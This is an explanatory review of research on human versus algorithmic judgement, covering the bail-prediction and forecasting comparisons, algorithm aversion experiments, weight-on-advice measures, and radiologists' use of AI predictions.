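Meehl recognised that a person sometimes knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. He imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learned that the professor had just broken his leg would be right to disregard the equation. Psychologists now call this a broken-leg case.

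Meehl still doubted that clinicians could use this argument very often. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. Clinicians' reasons for making an exception are usually much weaker, such as a theory about a patient's personality. In the bail example above, the rule is right in 75% of cases, so if a judge makes exceptions at random, three out of four of them will be wrong. To improve on the rule, she has to find cases in which it is wrong more than half the time. A feeling that a defendant is unreliable is unlikely to identify those cases.

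Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions to statistical rules. In one study they describe, a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% without the rule's answer and 75% with it, so they would have done better by always accepting it.

Exceptions can seem more common than they are because a formula's mistakes are easy to remember. Dawes knew of a hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had been shown to do better. He suggests that clinicians write down their predictions in advance so they can count their failures as well as their successes.

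Dawes found no study in which clinical judgement beat a formula when both used the same codable information. That comparison excludes broken-leg cases, in which the person knows an important fact that the formula leaves out, so it is only indirect evidence about a judge who hears things in court that are not in the data.

### The New York bail study

Bail decisions are a good test of the value of such private information, because judges see the defendant and a model has only the file. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases went to a judge for a release decision. They trained a model made up of many small branching rules on the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the model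 mainly predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date.

Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released missed court. In a simulation, following the model's ranking would have either cut crime by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to about 42% with no more crime. The researchers' term "crime" here mainly means missed court dates. Judges and the model need to be compared at the same jailing rate, because otherwise a judge who prefers to release more people would look like a poor forecaster.

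Selective labels make this comparison difficult, because we can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. One solution is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. This fails if the judges jailed them for good reasons that aren't in the file.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although the court assigns them similar cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, have the model jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Both groups come from similar sets of 100 people, and the researchers know the outcome for everyone in both. The model's choices led to less crime than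 the strict judges' did.

This comparison can test only the model's choices about which additional people to jail. It can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the lenient judges detained. The large gains in the simulation depend on releasing such people, so they rest partly on estimated outcomes, and I would trust their direction more than their size.

The comparison also assumes that judges are trying to prevent the outcome the model predicts. A judge who releases a defendant likely to abscond may be more worried about violence, racial disparities or what jail would do to the defendant's family. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing, so the first two concerns can't easily explain the judges' results. The records contain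 much less information about jobs and children, so some judges may have released people for their families' sake.

They also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information. Mullainathan, who worked on the study, has written elsewhere that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. Inconsistency is probably a large part of the explanation. But if a judge departs from her usual practice for a good reason that nobody recorded, that will also look like noise.

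### Language models against professionals

In most older studies, the person and the formula worked from the same facts, which people had chosen. A language model can search for its own information, so comparing it with a professional tests how well each finds information as well as how well each combines it. If the model forecasts better, it may have read more, combined the evidence better, or both.

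Forecasting tournaments provide the most direct comparisons because entrants make their predictions before anyone knows the answers. Until recently, people did better than bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of top forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though one of the differences could have been due to chance. The synthesis also gives reasons to doubt earlier claims that AI had caught up, since many came from tests on past events, whose outcomes can leak into the model's training data or search results.

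In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. This does not prove that the two groups are equally accurate. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with the systems' answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old forecasts as the baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the problem and plans to collect new human forecasts.

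Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, by 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had done clearly better than copying that price, after correcting for the number of tests. The best AI system and the superforecasters came close.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The questions covered about four months and included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

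This was a live contest, so leaked answers can't explain the result. But it was a single season, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which may favour a bot that can revise its forecasts at any hour. Together with the ForecastBench results, the win makes it hard to argue that good human forecasters have a general advantage on short-term questions. We don't know whether they keep an advantage on questions that span several years, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

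Diagnosis is harder to compare fairly. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or AI system began with a short description and had to ask for further history and tests. The system diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for 21 doctors. But the doctors were generalists who couldn't look anything up, and the journal tends to publish unusual cases. In an ordinary clinic, where many patients have minor complaints, a system that is good at recognising rare diseases might order too many tests.

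### From a good forecast to a good decision

A court that wants to act on a forecast needs to know what effect its action would have. The New York model estimates who will miss court if released under the usual arrangements. It doesn't estimate how much a text reminder would help a particular defendant, and the defendants at highest risk may not be those a reminder would help most.

Forecasters face the same difficulty with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct answer may not show what effect a decision would have.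 If crime tends to be higher in cities that hire more police, those cities may have been responding to crime, so a council would still not know what hiring more police would do.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes matter. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what they wanted a bullet to do, and asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those criteria. The ratings could rule out bullets that were worse in every respect, but choosing among the remaining eight depended on how to weigh stopping power against injury and the danger to bystanders. As Dawes recounts, the policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted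 all three equally. The bullet they chose this way was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

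## When do people choose to use an algorithm, and when do they refuse?

For decades, most explanations of why professionals reject algorithms relied on stories like the one about the hospital that dropped Goldberg's formula because it made obvious errors. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran experiments to test one explanation, that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person when both make mistakes.

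### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores, work experience and essay quality to forecast how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. The researchers told everyone that analysts had built a sophisticated statistical model that used the same facts.

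The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Another made 15 forecasts of their own, with the same feedback. A third group saw how both their own forecasts and the model's compared with the truth, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten.

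The model forecast better than the participants. Its forecasts correlated .53 with the true outcomes, compared with .16 for theirs, and choosing it would have earned them $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The study's test statistic implies that the share choosing the model was up to about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both sets of forecasts than among people who had not seen the model's.

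Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, instead asked participants to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The implied gap was smaller, at most about 15 points. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger study to check the result because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In another study, people chose between the model's forecasts and a different participant's. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

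Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a person make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

In every study that tested this, seeing the model perform made people less confident in it. In the admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. People who saw their own, larger errors did not lose much confidence in themselves.

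Some loss of confidence was justified. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about 6 right. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when people actually got about 2. A person who corrected both estimates would still have chosen the model. Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect doesn't fully explain the result. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

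Participants thought the model was more consistent than people, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this might expect to learn from her own mistakes but expect the model to keep making the same ones. The researchers asked these questions only to explore possible explanations, so this one still needs a direct test.

### Being allowed to change the answer

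Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to make people more willing to use a model they knew was imperfect. They asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and using the model's. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Another group could change the model's forecasts by any amount, but for only 10 of the 20 students, and 73% chose it.

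A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust a model's forecasts. Only 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2. People seem to want some say in the result without caring much how large it is. On average, they used only part of the adjustment allowed, changing forecasts by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

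People with an adjustable model made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm for later forecasts. The wish to adjust may not be specific to algorithms, since people in a supplementary study were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them.

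Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task, in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they could not change the predictions. Showing people how the model worked made no clear difference to their choice.

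A judge who receives a risk score already has this freedom because she can override the score. The low figures for an unchangeable model are more relevant to delegation, where a person has to accept whatever the system does.

### Preferring the algorithm

In the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about as likely to choose it as not, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Some papers nonetheless cite the experiments as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

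Their own experiments mostly compare advice from an algorithm with advice from other people. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and could then revise their guess. The estimate was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully say that it came from an algorithm or from people. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

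The same thing happened when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and how a stranger would feel about a possible date (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a society for decision research, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Logg and colleagues then gave 403 new participants the airline task from the 2015 experiments, with no information about how well anyone had done before. In the group choosing between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the model's, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the model's estimate and their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant.

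Professional experience may also make people less willing to take advice. When Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public, the professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Among people who received an algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This comparison covers only three forecasting questions, and in one of them the advised probability was 12% for an event that then happened, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy people lose by ignoring good advice.

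### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out the experiments in which people chose between an algorithm and a person.

| Choice | What people knew about the model's errors | Chose the algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or another participant | Nothing | 88% | Logg and colleagues |
| Model or themselves | Nothing | 66% | Logg and colleagues |
| Unchangeable model or themselves, bicycle rentals | Its average error | 51% | Bohlen and colleagues |
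| Unchangeable model or themselves, maths scores, online | Its average error | 47% | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| Unchangeable model or themselves, maths scores, laboratory | Its average error | 32% | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| Adjustable model or themselves, across these two tasks | Its average error | 68–76% | Dietvorst and colleagues; Bohlen and colleagues |

The tasks and participants also differed, so comparisons between rows are only suggestive unless they come from the same experiment. Within experiments, people's choices clearly depended on whether they had seen the model make errors, whether the alternative was their own judgment or someone else's, and whether they could adjust the result. These differences are enough to reconcile Dietvorst's findings with Logg's, because a person may prefer a model's judgment to a stranger's, prefer her own after seeing the model err, and accept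 the model again if she can adjust its result.

The findings also depend on what researchers measure. Someone who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice values it, but she might still choose her own answer if she had to use one or the other. Attitudes are an even less direct measure of behaviour. In one experiment that Logg and colleagues describe, people imagined themselves as patients and followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer, but their choice had no consequences for them. The experiment also compared a computer with a trained professional, whereas Logg's participants usually compared an algorithm with people like themselves.

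Some tasks also seem less suitable for an algorithm than others. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) summarises work by Castelo and colleagues in which people's reactions depended on whether a task seemed objective or subjective. Longoni and colleagues found that people resisted medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that it would ignore what was unusual about them. According to Bohlen and colleagues, one remedy researchers have developed is to present an algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics.

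Logg's dating experiment doesn't fit the objective–subjective distinction very well, because attraction is highly subjective. But participants were predicting someone else's reaction, which has a right answer, and their own tastes were not at stake. A patient, by contrast, is deciding about her own body and may know something about it that a general rule would miss.

In a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Qin and colleagues consider two influences on how people react to AI: how capable they think it is, and how much they think the decision needs to suit the individual. This distinction helps explain why evidence of accuracy may not persuade a patient. She can believe that a system diagnoses most people better than her doctor does and still doubt that it will do so for her. Whether her doubt is justified depends on what the system was trained on and how unusual her case is.

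### Does knowing more about AI make people more willing to use it?

Seeing a model make errors makes people less willing to use it, and people who know more about AI may also be less willing to use it. Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues (2025) reported that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more receptive to AI. They suggest that AI seems more magical to people who understand it less.

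Inouzhe Valdes reanalysed one of these studies, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. The overall link between knowing more about AI and using it less held up, but it came mainly from tools such as image generators and health apps. For these, the predicted chance that someone had never used a given tool rose from 50% among people with very low AI knowledge to 82% among people with very high knowledge. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. With different control variables, the link between AI knowledge and how often people used writing assistants was statistically clear, so it may be weak rather than absent.

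This is evidence about use, and people who don't use an algorithm haven't necessarily refused it. Someone who has never opened a meditation app, for example, may not want to meditate. The study also can't show that learning about AI makes people stop using it.

Logg and colleagues measured related kinds of knowledge, with mixed results. In the photograph experiment, people who were better with numbers relied more on the algorithm's advice. In the experiment with security professionals, people who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from any source. This evidence gives little support to the idea that people only need more education about AI to accept it.

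### When is refusing a mistake?

Dietvorst and colleagues call avoiding the model an error in their 2015 experiments, and it was one in the sense that it lowered people's expected earnings. Whether it was unreasonable depends on what each person knew. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts knew that these were often far off, but had no forecasts of their own to compare them with. Of the 90 people in the admissions study who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, 29 had done at least as well as the model over the 15 students. They had been lucky, but 15 cases were too few to make that obvious.

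People who saw that the model was more accurate than they were and still relied on their own judgment are harder to defend. Their pay depended on accuracy, and the researchers had told them that the model used the same information as they did. Few people at work are in this position. A doctor may have only the seller's word for a system's accuracy, or figures from a hospital whose patients are different from hers. She may also have information that the system lacks. These uncertainties give her reason to be cautious until someone compares the system's accuracy with hers on similar patients, and they are also a reason to make that comparison.

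Accuracy may not be the right test when the decision is about personal taste. Logg and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to prefer a close friend's recommendation to an unexplained algorithm's. The friend knows the person, and there may be no outside standard by which the algorithm is more accurate.

Blame can make refusing an algorithm reasonable for the person deciding but bad for the people affected. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 25 of every 100 patients on her own and would misdiagnose 20 if she always followed an algorithm. Following it would be better for her patients. But if colleagues and patients treat an error made with the algorithm as one and a half times as bad as an error made without it, she would be blamed as much for those 20 errors as for 30 of her own, so she is better off refusing. These figures are invented, but Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which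 people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person.

Fear of blame can also make people more willing to follow an algorithm's recommendation. Albright thinks this happened in Kentucky, where the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. Changing what happens to a doctor after a mistake may therefore do more to persuade her to use a better system than showing her another accuracy figure.

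### Deciding for an organisation

In organisations, the person who decides whether to introduce an algorithm is often not the one who has to work with it. Meyer takes four rules from Price for dividing tasks between people and machines. They are meant for deciding whether to introduce an algorithm, but each can also be a reason to refuse to use one.

The legal rule (*mandatory allocation*) can exclude an algorithm no matter how accurate it is. Meyer's example is EU data protection law, which limits when algorithms alone can make important decisions about people.

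Whether a person or a system does the task better (*balance of value*) may depend on the employee. Meyer cites research in which less knowledgeable users did worse with decision support than the system would have done alone, while experts gained little from it. An organisation might therefore reasonably introduce a system for only some staff.

A hospital might turn down an accurate system because maintaining it and checking its output would take staff time that could do more good elsewhere (*utilitarian and cost-based allocation*).

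Meyer puts algorithm aversion under the last of the four rules, *allocation for affective or cognitive support*, which concerns people's needs. He compares it to how people tolerate accidents by self-driving cars less readily than accidents by human drivers, even though self-driving cars may have fewer. An organisation that gives this rule a lot of weight may keep a less accurate process because people accept it. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for that acceptance, because the four rules don't cover this.

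Staff may not use a system even after their organisation has paid for it. Meyer cites a 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, which found that practitioners in clinics and hospitals used decision support in an average of 34.2% of the events where they could have. In an earlier survey of 183 clinical psychologists by Vrieze and Grove, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, 31% said they used algorithms when making clinical predictions. The two figures are similar, but the first is a share of opportunities to use a system and the second is a share of psychologists.

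An uptake of 34.2% is low, but it doesn't show that clinicians were wrong not to use the system in the other 65.8% of events. They may have distrusted it, been too busy to open it or already known what it would recommend. To find out whether they should have used it, a hospital would have to sample those events and check whether the system's advice would have improved what the clinicians did.

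## How much weight do people give an algorithm's advice?

A clinician who opens the system still has to decide how much its answer should change her own. Psychologists study this with the judge–advisor procedure, in which a participant answers a question, sees advice from another person or an algorithm, and then answers again. Most of the questions have numerical answers, such as the number of calories in an orange.

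The usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. Logg and colleagues' percentages for how far people moved towards an estimate are the same measure.

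### Why people stay close to their first answer

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term "egocentric discounting" for people's tendency to give others' opinions too little weight compared with their own. *Seeking advice* describes this as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements.

The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging lets some of the errors cancel. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 0.8. The best total weight also rises with the number of advisers. If each adviser is as accurate as the person, it is two thirds for two advisers and eight ninths for eight. Yaniv (2012) cites experiments in which the total weight people gave to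 other opinions was about the same whether there were two, four or eight of them.

One proposed cause is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for anyone else's. This can't fully explain how people weigh an algorithm's advice, because Logg's participants saw no reasons for the estimate in either condition, yet gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Yaniv and Kleinberger's other main idea, that advisers acquire reputations, may help explain the difference, since people may start with a higher opinion of an algorithm than of a stranger.

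*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* offers a more charitable explanation. It accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but points out that trusting people too readily can do serious harm outside the laboratory. Discounting advice might therefore be a sensible habit in general, even if it lowers their earnings in an experiment. This is plausible, but to test it researchers would need to show that people discount advice less when they have good reason to think that nobody is trying to mislead them.

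### Where the measure misleads

The formula works poorly when the first estimate and the advice are close. If someone first estimates 58, receives advice of 60 and gives a final estimate of 55, the weight is −1.5, although she has hardly changed her mind. If the first estimate and the advice are the same, the weight is undefined, even though the agreement may have made her much more confident.

An average weight can also describe behaviour that nobody shows. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it fully and 70% ignoring it. *Seeking advice* cites several studies in which people combined their own estimate with the advice in only some cases.

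Researchers can't tell much about whether someone weighted advice wrongly unless they know what the weight should have been. *Context of advice* points out that in many experiments the advice comes from an expert, so a participant who weights it equally with her own view still gives it too little weight. In other experiments, the best weight is uncertain, or the participant and the researcher have different views of what it is.

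Researchers can't measure how far a yes-or-no answer moves toward the algorithm's advice, so they count how often people switch answers. This misses changes in confidence. A doctor who goes from 10% to 45% sure that a patient has pneumonia has changed her estimate a lot, but she would still answer "no".

### The Bayesian benchmark

If people report probabilities, researchers can compare them with the answer from Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence, as how many times more common the evidence is when the answer is yes than when it is no. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

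Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A doctor sees a certain shadow on the X-rays of 60% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, so the shadow has a likelihood ratio of 3. An algorithm flags 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.

Suppose first that the shadow and the flag are independent, meaning that the algorithm flags ill patients equally often whether or not they have a shadow, and the same is true of patients who are not ill. Then 48 of the 100 ill patients and 36 of the other 900 have both. A patient with both therefore has a 48 in 84 chance of being ill, or 57%. The odds give the same answer: 1/9 × 3 × 4 = 12/9.

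But the algorithm may already have taken the shadow into account. Among flagged patients, the shadow is then just as common in those who are well as in those who are ill, so it adds no information once the doctor knows about the flag. The odds are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31%, and a doctor who still answers 57% has counted the shadow twice.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent can move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a doctor thinks from the X-ray that a patient has a 60% chance of pneumonia, and the algorithm says 30%. Only 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the algorithm's 30% looks like further evidence of illness, and combining the two estimates as if they were independent gives 85%. But if the algorithm has already used everything the doctor noticed, she should lower her estimate to 30%.

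### How radiologists used AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared professionals with this benchmark. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists reported the probability of various abnormalities and said whether each abnormality needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

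Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. But 33 of them read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore see how the same radiologist's view of the same patient changed. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as ground truth, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

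The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, the gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, so they gave it some weight. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its predictions were uncertain. The losses suggest that the radiologists weren't using Bayes' rule correctly. Extra information shouldn't make someone's judgements worse on average if she knows how reliable it is, since she could disregard it.

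Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by two departures from the benchmark. One is *automation neglect*, their term for giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. In their model, one weight applies to the log odds based on the radiologist's own evidence and another to the log likelihood ratio from the AI's, and both should be 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's, which gives an AI likelihood ratio of 4 the effect of a ratio of about 1.4.

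They call the other departure *signal dependence neglect*, which means treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own. The AI's evidence came from the same image the radiologists saw, so it overlapped a good deal with theirs.

Automation neglect alone would make the AI less helpful than it could be, but not harmful, because the radiologist would move in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between her evidence and the AI's can move her in the wrong direction. With the estimated weights, the doctor in the example above would go from 60% to about 67% after seeing the AI's 30%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the evidence as independent pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, where the AI increased radiologists' errors. In another 25.1%, it pointed in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced errors considerably.

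The finding that accuracy didn't improve is more secure than this explanation, which depends on a statistical model the researchers hadn't specified in advance. They also leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. Training on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with a radiologist's own might correct a misunderstanding, but it might not help someone who understands the overlap and still can't adjust for it.

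### Which cases to automate

If people use the AI badly, it may be better to divide the cases between the AI and people than to show everyone its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best arrangement for one abnormality, airspace opacity, given the cost of a missed diagnosis and about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. If a miss cost less than about $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If a miss were costly enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they would not see the AI's prediction.

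This calculation assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment even after learning that the AI had taken the easier cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) allows for behavior to change and tests its predictions in a second experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 people online each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw an AI estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best available in mid-2024. The researchers calibrated them so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true, and told participants that they had done so.

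The participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They did worse than the AI when it was confident, giving a probability below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was less certain. When it gave 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

This suggests automating decisions on the statements where the AI is confident and leaving the rest to people. In the second stage, with new participants, this arrangement was the most accurate. Showing people the AI's probabilities for the remaining statements made no detectable difference. When people had to decide on every statement, they did significantly better with the AI's probabilities than without them.

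The participants gave the AI too little weight, as the radiologists had, but apparently for a different reason. According to this study, they responded about as much as they should to the AI but far too much to their own evidence. They stayed overconfident even though they saw the correct answer after every statement. Telling such people more about the AI's accuracy may therefore do little good.

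The best division of work between people and AI also changes as AI improves. The researchers estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would give people a much smaller share of the statements and be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI judge them all. True-or-false statements based on Wikipedia are an easy case for automation, though, because people checking them rarely know anything an AI couldn't look up.

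### Changing a choice without changing a belief

In the work discussed so far, advice affects decisions by changing what people believe. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who may follow a recommendation because a mistake would be worse for her if she had gone against it.

Suppose a judge considers releasing someone who then misses court to be three times as bad as detaining someone who would have appeared. She should release a defendant if his chance of missing court is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and she expects trouble if she releases him and he misses court. If this trouble makes that mistake five times as bad as a needless detention, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. She will detain a defendant who she believes has a 20% chance of missing court,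 although with the same belief and no recommendation she would have released him.

A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If wrongly detaining someone against this recommendation adds 1 to her loss, her threshold rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 3 + 1), or 40%. This added loss may be small in practice, since a mistaken detention stays hidden.

The extra penalty for ignoring a recommendation may come from an audit or public criticism. It may also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure losses against the recommended action. In either case, the judge makes less use of information only she has. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer can reduce the problem by giving the recommendation less often if ignoring it carries a high penalty, or by making no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure.

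Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure these costs, though Albright's bail evidence fits the model. The paper does show why researchers need to ask about beliefs as well as choices. If they recorded only that the judge detained the defendant, she would appear to have given the algorithm's evidence a lot of weight, when she had given it none.

### Did the participants know enough to do better?

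Many studies conclude that people are biased in how they use AI advice. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that a study can support this conclusion only if it gives participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

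They give the example of an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights and lose money if they book one that is delayed or turn down one that isn't. The experimenter tells them that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights. If half of all flights are delayed, its warning of a delay is right 80% of the time, and people should follow it. If 10% are delayed, the warning is right only 31% of the time, and people should book anyway. A participant who ignores the warning may simply have guessed that delays are rare. The study would also show participants the AI's confidence in each prediction without making clear what that confidence means.

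Hullman and colleagues also object to scoring decisions by how they turn out. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't made a mistake, even if it stays dry, as long as her choice was the best one given the forecast and how bad it would be to get wet.

By this standard, the fact-checking study is stronger evidence of a mistake than the radiology study. Its participants knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, so they could have copied them whenever the AI was confident. The radiologists saw 50 examples and figures on the AI's past performance, but it is less clear that they could have worked out how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. This makes it harder to call them irrational, though patients lose the AI's potential benefit either way.

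In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to measure such losses. They consider cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and ask how well a rational decision-maker could choose between the two using the available information.

Suppose there are 100 such cases, all yes-or-no questions, so exactly one answer is right each time. In 60 of them, something about the case indicates that the AI has an 80% chance of being right. In the other 40, it has a 30% chance. These figures are invented.

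| How the person chooses | Times she follows the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
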